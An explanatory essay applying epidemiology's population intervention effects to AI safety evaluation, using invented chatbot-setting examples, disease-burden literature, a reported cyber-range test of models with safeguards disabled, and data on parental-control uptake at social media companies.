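# Population intervention effects in AI safety evaluation: reporting results at expected uptake

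## Full-coverage effects and effects at realistic coverage

A population intervention effect is the change in a population's average outcome that would result from moving a measure's coverage from its present level to a realistic new one. Epidemiologists developed the idea for public health, where a vaccine or a cash grant seldom reaches everyone. The same is true of many AI safety measures. A company may build a filter or parental control that works well for every user who has it, but most users may never have it.

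In an invented example, a chatbot has an optional setting that blocks certain harmful exchanges. There are 10 harmful events a month per 1,000 users when the setting is off for everyone and 4 when it is on for everyone. An evaluator who compared the two would report a fall of 6 per 1,000, or 60%. The company, however, expects only 20% of its users to turn the setting on. If those users are typical, then in every 1,000 users, the 200 with the setting on account for 0.8 events a month and the other 800 account for 8. The total is 8.8, a fall of 1.2 per 1,000. Both figures are correct, but only the fall of 1.2 estimates the setting's effect at the uptake the company expects.

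Uptake is the share of those offered a safety measure who turn it on or leave it on. Coverage is the share of the whole target population with the measure in force. If a company shows a safety setting to half of its users and 40% of that half turn it on, uptake is 40% and coverage is 20%. The target population can consist of people, requests, software agents or online services.

### Potential outcomes and the two effects

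Both figures in the chatbot case compare what happens under one condition with what would happen under another. Greenland (2005), in *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation*, lists the requirements for such a comparison: a subject, which may be one person or a whole population, at least two alternative actions, and an outcome measured after the action. A potential outcome is the outcome the subject would have under a stated condition, whether or not that condition occurs. For a chatbot user, Y(1) is the outcome with the setting on and Y(0) is the outcome with it off. The setting is either on or off in any given month, so an observer sees only one of these outcomes. In this framework, the other outcome still has a definite value, but it is unknown.

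Greenland defines an effect as a numerical contrast, such as a difference or a ratio, between the outcomes of two actions in the same subject. An action therefore has an effect only relative to another action. In Greenland's example, smoking a pack of cigarettes a day can cause lung cancer relative to not smoking and can prevent it relative to smoking two packs. Likewise, a description of "the effect of the safety setting" is incomplete unless it names the alternative.

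The usual alternative is a world in which nobody has the measure. Write E[ ] for the average over the population. The full-coverage effect is then

E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)],

the average outcome if the measure covered everyone minus the average if it covered no one. In the chatbot case it is 4 − 10 = −6 per 1,000, where the minus sign means fewer harmful events. Statisticians also call this quantity the average treatment effect or the average causal effect, and Rudolph et al. (2021) describe it as the one that investigators typically estimate.

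The population intervention effect replaces both extremes:

E[Y at new coverage] − E[Y at present coverage].

When current coverage is between 0% and 100%, the full-coverage effect compares two hypothetical worlds, while the population intervention effect compares one hypothetical world with the real one, whose average outcome an evaluator can measure. The population intervention effect is also closer to what a decision-maker controls. Greenland points out that health practitioners control only their advice and prescriptions, while many social and personal factors influence what a patient takes. Similarly, a developer with an optional setting decides whom to show it to and whether it starts on or off, but users decide whether to use it.

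### The simple scaling rule

The population intervention effect equals the full-coverage effect multiplied by expected uptake if uptake is unrelated to benefit and there is no interference. No interference means that one user's outcome does not depend on whether the measure covers other users.

Let A equal 1 for a user with the setting on and 0 for a user with it off. Without interference, each user's outcome is

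Y = Y(0) + A × [Y(1) − Y(0)].

The bracket holds the change that the setting makes for that particular user. Now average over everybody. The average of Y(0) is the rate of harm with no coverage at all. The rest averages out to the share of users with the setting on, multiplied by the average change among those users. If uptake is unrelated to benefit, that average change is the same as in the whole population, which makes it the full-coverage effect. At coverage c, therefore,

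E[Y at coverage c] = E[Y(0)] + c × (E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]).

Write this line once for the new coverage and once for the present coverage, and subtract. The term E[Y(0)] drops out, which leaves

population intervention effect = (new coverage − present coverage) × full-coverage effect.

In the chatbot setting, raising coverage from 0% to 20% has an effect of 0.20 × (−6) = −1.2 per 1,000. Raising it from 20% to 50% has a further effect of 0.30 × (−6) = −1.8 per 1,000.

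| Coverage | Harmful events per 1,000 users | Change from no coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0 | 0 |
| 20% | 8.8 | −1.2 |
| 50% | 7.0 | −3.0 |
| 100% | 4.0 | −6.0 |

Adjusting for coverage can reverse the ranking of two interventions. Suppose the company could instead build a weaker filter, which cuts harmful events only from 10 to 7, and ship it switched on, with 90% of users leaving it on. The filter's full-coverage effect is −3, half that of the optional setting. At its expected coverage, its effect is 0.90 × (−3) = −2.7, more than twice the optional setting's −1.2. A company that could implement only one and compared only full-coverage effects would choose the optional setting, which would prevent fewer harmful events.

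The condition on uptake allows some people to benefit more than others. *Effect Modification and Its Impact on Preventable and Attributable Fractions* (Gonçalves and Suzuki, 2026) describes a hypothetical trial in a population of three groups, with 50%, 30% and 20% of its members. A preventive treatment cuts the risk of disease from 50% to 30% in the largest group, from 30% to 20% in the middle one and from 16% to 12% in the smallest. The full-coverage effect is the weighted average of these changes, a fall of 13.8 percentage points. In the trial, half of each group is randomly assigned to treatment, and the overall risk is 30.3%. Treating everyone would lower it to 23.4%, a fall of 6.9 points. This is half of 13.8, which matches the rule for a rise in coverage from 50% to 100%. The rule holds even though the benefit in the largest group is five times that in the smallest, because treatment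 was assigned at random.

Outside a randomised trial, both conditions often fail. People who turn a safeguard on may gain much more or much less from it than people who leave it off would (selective uptake), and one user's risk may well depend on how many others the safeguard covers. The scaling rule is a reasonable first estimate when an evaluator knows nothing about who will adopt a measure, but the evaluator should replace it as soon as there is evidence about who will.

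### From attributable fractions to population intervention models

Epidemiologists were comparing real populations with altered ones well before they put the comparison in terms of potential outcomes. O’Connell and Ferguson (2022), in *Pathway-specific population attributable fractions*, trace the practice to 1953, when Levin introduced a way to estimate the percentage of lung cancers that would not have occurred if nobody had smoked. This is the population attributable fraction. In present notation, with Y = 1 for a person who has the disease and Y(0) for the outcome without the harmful exposure, it is

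[P(Y = 1) − P(Y(0) = 1)] / P(Y = 1).

The first term is the risk in the actual population, smokers and non-smokers together, so the fraction depends on how common smoking is as well as how dangerous it is. Levin and his contemporaries defined the fraction using ordinary conditional probabilities, with no explicit account of causation. O’Connell and Ferguson argue that this contributed to lasting confusion about what the fraction measures.

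For protective measures, the corresponding quantity is the preventable fraction, which uses the risk with everyone protected instead of the risk with nobody exposed. Gonçalves and Suzuki count both fractions as population intervention effects. They also show that the numerator of the preventable fraction equals the share of people who lack the protection multiplied by the effect it would have on them. With the chatbot setting at 20% coverage, extending it to the other 80% of users would prevent 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 events per 1,000, or about 55% of the present 8.8.

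One objection to such figures is that nobody knows how to make a whole population stop smoking. An attributable fraction assumes a reduction in risk, and Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, asks which available intervention would cause it. Levine argues that only a discussion of specific interventions and their likely consequences can answer this, not better statistical models or data. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package*, which describes software for the calculation, gives two reasons why the fractions tend to look too optimistic. Eliminating a risk factor may be close to impossible, and people who give up a harmful exposure, such as former smokers, may remain at higher risk than people who never had it.

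Impact fractions answer part of this objection. They replace the elimination of a risk factor with a partial change in how common it is. The calculation needs the share of the population in each exposure category now (P), the share after the intervention (P*), and the relative risk in each category (RR):

impact fraction = (Σ P × RR − Σ P* × RR) / Σ P × RR.

In the chatbot case, a user without the setting has 2.5 times the risk of a user with it. At 20% coverage the sum is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.2, and at 50% it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.75. The impact fraction is 0.45/2.2, or about 20%. This agrees with the scaling rule, since 1.8 is about 20% of 8.8. In practice, *Population attributable risk of key modifiable risk factors associated with non-exclusive breastfeeding*, a study of Nigeria, reports both attributable fractions, which assume complete elimination of each risk factor, and impact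 fractions for a "feasible minimum", a level of risk that some population has already achieved.

Fractions also have a drawback for safety work, because they don't show how common a harm is. A 20% reduction looks the same whether the harm affects one user in a hundred or one in a million. The population intervention effect is a difference, so it reflects how many events are prevented.

The name comes from *Population Intervention Models in Causal Inference*, by the biostatisticians Hubbard and van der Laan (2005). They started from marginal structural models, an established family of methods that describe how outcomes would be distributed if everyone received a given treatment. They argued that in many applications the quantity of interest is the gap between that hypothetical distribution and the actual distribution in the target population. Because this gap describes the effect of a hypothetical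 intervention on the population, they called their models intervention models. They covered differences and ratios of averages, as well as comparisons of entire distributions, which can reveal a change at the extremes even when the average barely changes.

The journal version, *Population intervention models in causal inference* (2008), focuses on differences and ratios and provides two kinds of estimator. One gives extra weight to people who received a treatment that was unusual for people like them, so that the treated group represents the whole population. The other, called doubly robust, combines a model of who receives treatment with a model of the outcome, and remains valid if either model is correct. The paper examines both in simulated data. Simulations can show that an estimator recovers the right number from a limited sample, but not that the number helps anyone decide on a policy.

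Hubbard and van der Laan's contrast is narrower than the definition above because it compares the actual population with one in which everybody has the same treatment. For the chatbot setting at 20% coverage, that comparison yields −4.8 per 1,000, although no one expects coverage to reach 100%. Edwards, Cole and colleagues (2016), in *An Illustration of Inverse Probability Weighting to Estimate Policy-Relevant Causal Effects*, come closer to what a planner needs. They compare outcomes under the observed exposure pattern with outcomes under the pattern an intervention would produce, which may fall well short of full coverage.

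Research on pregnancy and HIV treatment illustrates how much the two kinds of effect can differ. *Pregnancy and Virologic Response to Antiretroviral Therapy in South Africa* (Westreich, Cole and colleagues, 2011) followed 5,494 women who had started treatment in Johannesburg, 541 of whom became pregnant. The rate of virologic failure, the point at which drugs no longer keep the virus suppressed, was about a third higher with pregnancy than without it (hazard ratio 1.34). Westreich returned to the topic in 2014 and estimated both the effect of pregnancy compared with no pregnancy and the effect of an intervention on the population.

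Only about 10% of the women in the 2011 figures became pregnant, so the population effect is bound to be small. If we treat the hazard ratio as a ratio of risks and count every woman who became pregnant as exposed throughout, then preventing all the pregnancies would reduce treatment failures by roughly 3%, and a contraception programme that prevented half of them would reduce failures by under 2%. The increase of a third matters to a doctor advising one woman, but a health ministry choosing between programmes needs the 2% or 3%. In 2017 Westreich called the first kind of measure an "exposure effect", which compares being exposed with not being exposed, and the second a "population intervention effect", which compares the population as it is with the population after an intervention.

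Usage still varies. *Causes and consequences of child growth faltering in low-resource settings* defines the population intervention effect as the change in children's average size, on a standardised scale, if the entire population's exposure moved to an ideal level. This is again the effect of complete elimination, under the newer name. Readers who see the term in a report therefore need to check which coverage levels were used.

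Some studies report both comparisons. *Modeling Cash Plus Other Psychosocial and Structural Interventions to Prevent HIV* examines several interventions, including a child support grant paid to South African households. It compares girls' risk of HIV if all of them lived in households with the grant to their risk if none did. It also compares universal receipt to the observed coverage of 79.7%. Under the scaling rule, the second difference can be only about a fifth as large as the first, however protective the grant is, because about four in five households already had it.

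The extra comparison takes such a study little extra work. *Modeling the Impact of Social Determinants of Health on HIV* describes the method, known as the g-formula. Analysts fit a regression of HIV incidence on receipt of the grant and on confounders, the background factors that influence both. They then set the confounders to match the population of interest, assign the grant in the pattern they want to study, and use the fitted model to predict incidence. The same regression can be used for no coverage, observed coverage or full coverage. An inadequate list of confounders weakens the predictions for every pattern alike.

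The full-coverage effect is still valid. Rudolph et al. call a population with no intervention the "natural course" and say that whether to compare against it depends on the research question. We need the full-coverage effect to judge whether a measure works, and the effect at realistic coverage to predict what will happen if we introduce it.

### Why AI safety tests yield all-or-nothing figures

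A typical test of an AI safeguard runs the same model on the same prompts with the safeguard on and off, and compares how often harmful output appears. The evaluator therefore sees both potential outcomes for every prompt, apart from random variation in the model's answers, which repeated runs average out. The full-coverage effect on those prompts can then be calculated with little extra work. In medicine, a patient cannot both take a drug and not take it in the same month, so epidemiologists have to estimate the outcome they could not see.

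In a bench test, every run with the safeguard on is at 100% coverage and every run with it off is at zero. In deployment, coverage may fall between the two because some users ignore the settings menu and some business customers switch a filter off to save money. Bench tests also measure harmful answers per 1,000 test prompts, while a planner needs harmful events per 1,000 users. A fall in the first can differ from a fall in the second, because test prompts are often chosen for being likely to provoke harm. An evaluator has to convert between them, using data on what people really ask, before applying the scaling rule.

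The omission hardly matters for some safeguards. If a developer applies a filter to every response of its own service, coverage of that service is close to 100%, and the effect of introducing the filter there nearly equals the full-coverage effect. The two effects differ more for measures that someone has to turn on, install or pay for, or that someone can remove.

No AI safety evaluation is known to report a population intervention effect under that name, so making it the headline figure is still a proposal. Nobody has yet shown that evaluators can forecast a safeguard's coverage well enough for the figure to be worth reporting, or that readers would make better decisions with it. Evaluators who try it should also report the full-coverage effect, because very different safeguards can have the same population effect. The optional chatbot setting yields only −1.2 per 1,000 because four in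 five users do not have it. A weak filter that reached everyone and cut harmful events from 10 to 8.8 per 1,000 would also yield −1.2. The setting needs a more prominent place in the product or a different default, while the filter needs more engineering.

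## Choosing which coverage levels to compare

Before calculating a population intervention effect, an evaluator chooses whose decision the figure will inform, what counts as a unit of coverage, which baseline to use, and which new coverage level to compare with that baseline. These choices are easiest to make in that order. A decision-maker can change coverage only for certain people or systems, and only by certain actions, so the evaluator can rule out many comparisons after identifying the decision-maker.

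### Whose decision the figure is for

In the invented example, several people might want to know the effect of the optional chatbot setting. A user deciding whether to turn it on controls only whether they themselves are covered. A product manager deciding whether to advertise it to everyone who signs up can influence coverage among one company's customers. A regulator considering a rule that every chatbot company must offer such a setting can influence coverage across a whole market.

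Public health researchers face a similar difficulty when they call a risk factor "modifiable". Alwan, Stannard and colleagues (2024), in *Risk factors for ill health*, found 1,222 PubMed entries with "modifiable risk" in the title, but no specific definition of "modifiable". They argue that its meaning depends on the context, and that the potential for change can differ between individuals, communities and countries. For instance, a smoker can join a programme to quit, while a government can tax cigarettes. In the chatbot case, the company can change the default, but a user has to accept it. A coverage level can therefore be realistic for one reader of an evaluation but not for another.

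### What counts as a unit of coverage

The same measure can have very different coverage depending on whether the evaluator counts people or requests. Suppose 1,000 people send the chatbot 200,000 requests a month, and 200 of those people have the setting on. The setting then covers 20% of people. If those 200 are light users who send 100 requests each, it covers 20,000 requests, or 10% of the total. If they are heavy users who send 400 each, it covers 80,000 requests, or 40%.

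Whether to measure coverage in people or in requests depends on how the harm arises. Suppose that every request carries the same risk, that there would be 10 harmful events a month with no coverage, and that the setting prevents 60% of harmful events wherever it is on. If 20% of people had the setting, an evaluator who counted people would predict 1.2 fewer events a month. The setting would actually prevent 0.6 events if those people were light users who sent 10% of requests, and 2.4 if they were heavy users who sent 40%. Counting people would be correct if each person's risk were the same however many requests they sent.

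The evaluator must measure coverage and the full-coverage effect in the same unit. Developers may prefer to count requests or accounts because their logs already contain them, but one person may hold several accounts, and a setting on one doesn't affect the others. A software agent may also send thousands of requests while carrying out one task for one person. If the harm is a botched task, such as a deleted database, the share of tasks covered is more informative than the share of requests.

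For a regulator, the units may be services or developers. If three of ten companies adopt a safeguard and those three serve 90% of all users, coverage is 30% of companies and 90% of users. The percentage of users is the better guide to accidental harm, but it is a poor guide to deliberate misuse because an attacker can switch to one of the other seven companies.

An evaluator also has to say which population the units belong to. UNC's *AJPH editorial proposes a ‘causal impact’ framework*, a summary of an editorial by Westreich and colleagues, gives the example of a drug that prevents HIV better in women than in men. If women are overrepresented in the trial, the drug will look more effective than it would be in the wider population. Volunteers who test a chatbot setting may also differ from its ordinary users in ways that change the setting's effect, and no choice of coverage level would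 correct for that.

### The baseline

The baseline can be a world without the measure or a world in which present practice continues. If the chatbot setting now covers 20% of users and a campaign would raise that to 50%, the effect is −3.0 harmful events per 1,000 users against no measure and −1.8 against present practice. A company deciding whether to pay for the campaign needs the −1.8, because present use already prevents the other 1.2 events. The larger figure would suit a company deciding whether to keep the setting or abolish it. For a new measure, the two baselines are the same.

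Researchers who estimate the burden of disease make a related distinction between attributable and avoidable burden. *Global, regional, and national comparative risk assessment*, part of the Global Burden of Disease study, defines attributable burden as how much less disease there would be today if past exposure had been different. Avoidable burden is how much future disease a change in exposure now could prevent. A developer needs the first kind of figure to account for last year's incidents and the second to plan next year's safeguards.

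When a coverage level is only planned, the harm may change for other reasons before that level is reached. *The methodology of quantitative risk assessment studies* gives the example of a new road. Comparing disease from air pollution ten years after the road is built with disease today would mix the effect of the road with the effect of changes in the vehicles on it. The outcomes at the two coverage levels therefore have to be for the same population at the same time.

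The mistake can reverse the sign of an effect. Suppose the chatbot's coverage rises from 20% to 50% over a year in which people start to use it for riskier purposes, so that every rate of harm goes up by half. The rate at 50% coverage would be 10.5 events per 1,000 users instead of 7.0. If coverage had stayed at 20%, the rate would have been 13.2, so the campaign prevented 2.7 events per 1,000 users. Comparing 10.5 with today's rate of 8.8 would wrongly suggest that the campaign added 1.7.

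Coverage may also change without the campaign. If it would have risen to 25% anyway, the campaign is responsible only for the rise from 25% to 50%. "Present practice" is therefore best understood as what would happen by the stated date if the decision-maker did nothing new. *The future excess fraction model for calculating burden of disease* recommends estimates that start from current exposure, partly because policymakers readily understand them. Policymakers can more easily dismiss past exposure as a problem that has gone away.

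### Actions, not the removal of a harm

Before picking a new coverage level, an evaluator has to decide what kind of change it represents. Greenland's 2005 paper criticises a habit in health policy of estimating what would follow if a harm disappeared, without saying what would make it disappear. The effect of "removing lung cancer", for example, is undefined until somebody specifies how it is removed. Greenland describes a lifelong heavy smoker who develops lung cancer at 51 and dies of it at 54. If someone had persuaded him never to start smoking, he might have lived much longer, since his risk of heart disease would also have been far lower. But if an unusually successful chemotherapy had cured the tumour, he might have died soon afterwards of a heart attack that smoking had also helped to cause.

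A safety team that estimates the benefit of "eliminating harmful exchanges" has the same problem. The company could filter answers, close accounts or withdraw the chatbot. Each would prevent some harmful exchanges, but the actions would differ in how many useful answers people lost and what those people did next.

Greenland concludes that figures for policy should describe the effects of actions that someone can carry out, such as anti-smoking campaigns or food programmes. Assuming that a harm vanishes may draw money away from problems with good remedies and towards more common problems that are harder to prevent. It also obscures an action's other effects. Even a partial fall in tobacco use prevents heart disease as well as lung cancer, whereas a better treatment for lung cancer reduces only that disease and leaves survivors exposed to the other risks of smoking. To give a sense of scale,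 O'Connell and Ferguson use the example of a cigarette tax, which might cut the number of cigarettes people smoke by 5%.

Priorities can change when the comparison uses feasible improvements instead of eliminating each risk factor entirely. *Population attributable risk of key modifiable risk factors associated with non-exclusive breastfeeding* attributes 22.8% of cases of non-exclusive breastfeeding in Nigeria to low maternal education and 9.7% to too few antenatal visits. With feasible improvements, the reduction is 0.5% for education and 5.4% for antenatal care, because the share of mothers without antenatal care might fall from 22% to 5%, while the share without education might fall only from 23% to 22%.

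Eliminating all four risk factors that have a feasible scenario would prevent 52.8% of cases, while feasible changes to them would prevent 10.5%. The second estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.4% to 24.7%, and it depends on what earlier programmes achieved. It is still more relevant to a health ministry's question than the more precise 52.8%.

When a setting is optional, a company can influence coverage but not dictate it, so Greenland's argument applies to coverage too. An evaluator should therefore state the action, such as a prompt or a new default, and the coverage expected from it. Two actions that each lead to 50% coverage could have different effects, because a prompt will mostly recruit people who want the setting, while a new default for recent accounts will cover whoever joined recently.

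Epidemiologists have disputed parts of this approach, though they have disputed the part about policy less. Susser and Schwartz (2005), in *Are social causes so different from all other causes?*, agree that identifying a cause and evaluating an intervention against it are separate tasks. For example, if people could no longer smoke, they might drink more or gain weight, and the collapse of the cigarette industry might cause unemployment and ill health in some regions. A study that compares smokers with similar non-smokers does not measure these effects.

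A later dispute concerned whether an intervention has to be feasible. Critics said that it need only be well defined. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016) replied in *Authors’ Reply to: VanderWeele et al.* that the idea of an intervention was itself unclear, and that most teaching examples were feasible in practice. For safety evaluations, full coverage is usually well defined, so its effect is a legitimate quantity even if nobody could achieve that coverage, but whether a planner can use the number depends on feasibility.

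### Four labels for the new level

Murray and Lopez, who developed the framework behind the Global Burden of Disease study's risk estimates, distinguished four alternative levels of exposure to a risk. The theoretical level carries the lowest risk for the population, whether or not anyone could reach it. The plausible level is imaginable, though *Burden of disease from inadequate water, sanitation and hygiene* adds that it need not be likely or feasible in the near future. The feasible level is one that some population has already reached. *Societal costs of air pollution-related health hazards* describes the cost-effective level as the one that would result from applying every existing intervention that is worth its cost.

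The labels carry over to the coverage of a safety measure. With invented levels for the chatbot setting, which now covers 20% of users, they might look like this:

| Scenario | Basis for the level | Coverage | Change in harmful events per 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | Least harm, attainable or not | 100% | −4.8 |
| Plausible | Imaginable if the setting were on by default | 90% | −4.2 |
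| Feasible | A comparable service has reached it | 50% | −1.8 |
| Cost-effective | Every prompt and reminder worth its cost | 35% | −0.9 |

The effect in the most optimistic row is more than five times that in the least optimistic, although the setting is the same in all four. A report should give the coverage level as well as the label, because researchers apply the labels loosely. The study of water and sanitation used different scenarios for different diseases, depending on the evidence available. In its "plausible" scenario for diarrhoea, everyone boils and filters their drinking water and washes their hands with soap, but basic sanitation in each community only has to exceed 75%.

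Whether a coverage level can be labelled feasible depends heavily on which services count as comparable. A chatbot for schools might reach 90% coverage because teachers manage the accounts, but that is little evidence of what a chatbot for adults would reach. Levels can also come from official targets. *Adult Mortality Attributable to Preventable Risk Factors for Non-Communicable Diseases and Injuries*, a study of Japan, used clinical guidelines and national health goals to obtain gains "more realistic than theoretical minimums". A company's own target is weaker evidence, since the company may set it for publicity and miss it.

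The theoretical level is also not always 100%. A filter on questions about hacking may protect most people but hinder those who defend networks, in which case harm would be lowest with some users exempt. *Causes and consequences of child growth faltering in low-resource settings* makes a similar calculation, estimating both the effect of moving every child to the same ideal level and the effect of giving each child the level that carries the lowest risk for a child with those characteristics.

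For a headline figure, the evaluator needs to forecast the coverage that a named action will probably produce. None of the four scenarios gives this expected level. A feasible level is one that another population reached, perhaps with more money or more willing users. The scenarios are useful as limits on the forecast. For example, if a company predicts 70% coverage for the chatbot setting when no comparable service has passed 50%, it should explain why.

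### When full or zero coverage should lead

For some decisions, the headline result should be the full-coverage effect instead. A user deciding whether to turn on the chatbot setting should see this effect, a fall from 10 harmful events per 1,000 users to 4. If one person's risk does not depend on other people's settings, the benefit to this user is the same whether 20% or 90% of the others have it on. The figure is an average, so a user who faces unusual risks may gain more or less. The full-coverage effect also suits a developer who can impose a measure on every request, and an engineer comparing two versions of a filter before release.

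Other decisions depend on what a model could do with no safeguards, so the relevant figure is the outcome at zero coverage rather than a difference between two levels. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports such a test. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network for testing attacks. Both OpenAI models in the title broke into it in every completed run, without human help. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The models' cyber safeguards were disabled for the test, and AISI notes that the results do not reflect performance where safeguards are engaged, as in public deployment.

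*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's caveats about the network's own protections. The network had automated protection on its machines, but no security team and no human or AI response to incidents. One Windows defence was off for technical reasons, and an error in the router's configuration gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. So coverage was zero for OpenAI's safeguards and for active defenders, and partial for the defences built into the network. A report on a zero-coverage test should list which protections were absent, because "unprotected" could otherwise refer to either the model or its target.

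OpenAI makes at least one decision that requires measuring a model's capability without safeguards. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. When early tests of Astra could not rule out that level, OpenAI stepped up its testing of safeguards and security controls. Measuring capability with the safeguards on would have made the reasoning circular, because good safeguards would have made the model look weak and so seem to need fewer of them.

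Organisations that defend networks also need to know the unprotected capability. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the test with advice for all of them, and its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) describes AI progress as changing their "risk calculus". A hospital or bank cannot control which model an attacker uses, and some attackers will use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. AISI found earlier in 2026 that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that lag persists, a zero-coverage test of a closed model gives defenders a few months' warning of similar abilities in open-weight models. AISI cautions that the finding does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the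 most recent jumps.

The Zero Energy result cannot be used to forecast attacks through OpenAI's public service. That would require knowing the coverage and strength of the safeguards there, and how many people try to get around them.

### Three objections

One of several objections to leading with expected coverage in most other decisions is that an average hides rare catastrophes. Suppose one measure prevents 1.2 minor incidents per 1,000 users a month, while another prevents only 0.3 but also cuts the yearly chance of a major disaster from 2% to 1%. If the headline result counts incidents, the first measure looks much better, but most people would consider it the wrong choice.

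Greenland argues that policy figures should not be limited to a single number, because any action has several consequences and people value them differently. Some smokers, for example, say they would rather die earlier of heart disease or cancer than live long enough to lose their mental faculties. A total of "healthy years lost" replaces their preferences with somebody else's. An evaluation can similarly list minor incidents and disasters separately, each at the expected coverage, and leave readers to weigh them.

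This answer has two weaknesses. There may be no past disasters from which to estimate the 2%. A determined attacker will also look for what the measure doesn't cover, so 99% coverage may remove much less than 99% of the danger. Where a single failure could be disastrous, I would put the zero-coverage test first and treat the average as supporting information.

Expected uptake is also partly the developer's own choice, which makes it awkward to rely on. A company could bury the chatbot setting in a menu, forecast 20% uptake and then report, accurately, that the setting would achieve little. The forecast would make the company's decision look like a fact about its users. Susser and Schwartz give a reason to be suspicious of such forecasts when they argue that researchers' judgements about what can be changed owe more to values than to data. Cigarette smoking once seemed easy to change but has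 proved extremely difficult to reduce worldwide, while education levels seemed harder to raise but have risen across much of the world.

The best protection is to report the effect under each design the developer could have chosen. If the setting would cover 20% of users from a menu and 90% as a default, its effects against no measure are −1.2 and −5.4 per 1,000. Readers can then see that the difference of 4.2 comes from the design. Alwan and colleagues propose several questions for judging whether a risk factor is modifiable, including whether its causes are modifiable. Many causes of uptake are, because the company decides where the setting appears, what it costs and whether it starts on. Outsiders may not know how many customers the company would lose with a different default, so they cannot always tell whether it chose poorly or was constrained. Coverage at comparable services at least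 gives them a figure that the company did not produce.

If the population intervention effect is reported alone, a low figure may also lead readers to reject a good measure that had a bad rollout. This is the main reason to report the full-coverage effect next to it. Together, the two show where further work would help most. At 20% coverage, improving the chatbot setting so that it stopped 80% of harmful events instead of 60% would prevent another 0.4 events per 1,000 users. Raising coverage from 20% to 30% without improving the setting would prevent another 0.6, provided that the new users resembled the old ones. A manager who saw only the population intervention effect of −1.2 might cancel the setting. Seeing only the full-coverage effect of −6 might lead the manager to assign more engineers to it, when the easiest improvement could be a prompt on the sign-up page.

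## Forecasting how many people will use a safety measure

The chatbot company's expected uptake of 20% has so far been an assumption. To replace it with an estimate, an evaluator can split coverage into steps, use evidence from earlier safety measures to estimate the share of users who complete each step, and multiply those shares. The evidence is patchy, and much of it comes from the companies that make the products, but it is good enough to rule out many optimistic forecasts.

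### Six steps to working coverage

Six conditions must hold before a measure protects someone. The person must be eligible, meaning the measure exists in their country and on their version of the product. The service must correctly identify them as someone the measure is for, which is an obstacle for any protection based on age, including ChatGPT's protections for teenagers. The service must then offer them the measure. Somebody must switch it on, and it must stay on until the date of the forecast. Finally, the measure must work as its maker describes.

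Coverage is the product of the six shares, but only if each is a share of the people who passed the step before. Suppose the chatbot company makes a version of its setting for teenagers, a million of whom use the service:

| Step | Share of those who passed the previous step | Teenagers remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 90% | 900,000 |
| Correctly identified | 70% | 630,000 |
| Offered the setting | 80% | 504,000 |
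| Switched on | 10% | 50,400 |
| Kept on for six months | 75% | 37,800 |
| Working as described | 80% | 30,240 |

Coverage is 3.0%. If this version works as well as the original setting, its effect on all teenagers is 0.030 × (−6), or about −0.18 per 1,000. An evaluator who mistook the 10% in the fourth row for coverage would report −0.6, an effect more than three times as large.

The easiest mistake is to use a percentage of the wrong group. The company's dashboard might show that 50.4% of all its teenage users received the offer. That figure is correct but already accounts for teenagers who were ineligible or whom the company mistook for adults. Multiplying it by 90% and 70% again would count those losses twice and give 31.8%.

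Even a process with few steps can lose nearly everyone. *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*, a 2025 report on Instagram by the child-safety campaign group Fairplay and its partners, cites estimates by Meta, Instagram's owner, that fewer than 1% of people who have a harmful experience there report it, and that 2% of those who report it get help. By these estimates, at most two in 10,000 people who have a harmful experience get help by reporting it.

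### How many families use parental controls

By the end of 2022, fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had turned on parental supervision. Social Media Today quotes this figure from The Washington Post's *Meta says its parental controls protect kids. But hardly anyone uses them*, which attributes it to unnamed people familiar with the matter. Among the families who had turned it on, only a single-digit percentage of parents had changed any of their child's settings, so fewer than 1% of teenagers had a parent who had done so. The other supervised teenagers count as covered if the protection is letting parents see whom their child follows, but not if it is a time limit, which a parent has to set.

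*Testimony of Mark Zuckerberg* (Zuckerberg, 2024), a statement to the US Senate by Meta's chief executive, reports a much higher percentage. More than 90% of the American parents and teenagers who chose supervision on Facebook or Instagram were still using it 30 days later. This is a share of adopters, so it belongs in the fifth row of the chain. Reading it as a share of all teenagers would overstate coverage at least ninefold if adoption was still below 10%.

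In May 2026, Meta announced in *New Supervision Tools Give Parents Insights Into Their Teen's Algorithm and More* that the number of American teenagers in Instagram supervision had more than doubled in a year. Meta gave neither the starting number nor the new total, so the rise could have been from 2% of teenagers to just over 4%, or from 10% to just over 20%. Doubling the 2022 figure would not give a reliable total, because enrolment may have changed between then and 2025, when the year of growth began.

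Snapchat's figures leave it unclear what share of its teenage users are covered by its supervision tool, Family Center. At a January 2024 hearing, recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-497*, Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, estimated that Snapchat had 20 million teenage users in the United States. He said that about 200,000 parents used Family Center and about 400,000 teenagers had linked their accounts. That is one supervising parent for every 100 teenagers, but 2% of teenagers linked. The share of teenagers linked is the better measure of coverage because the tool is meant to protect teenagers. A month later, in *Questions for the Record for Mr. Evan Spiegel*, Spiegel (2024) repeated both counts alongside a total of 60 million daily users aged 13 to 17 worldwide. If the 400,000 linked teenagers are also a worldwide count, coverage was only about 0.7%.

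Discord, a chat service, had even fewer. Its chief executive, Citron (2024), told the senators in writing that 15,000 parents were connected to 15,500 users under 18 on 2 February 2024. The Hill gives Discord's total as about 2.7 million monthly users under 18 in the United States alone, which puts coverage at or below 0.6%. The tool was then little more than six months old. According to the U.S. Senate record, Citron said that everyone who opened Discord had received an alert about it, so a lack of publicity inside the app does not explain the low figure. But the alert would not have reached a parent without a Discord account, and Snapchat's banner for Family Center had the same limitation. A forecaster therefore has to check whether a parental tool was offered to parents as well as to their children.

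### Whether the measure works

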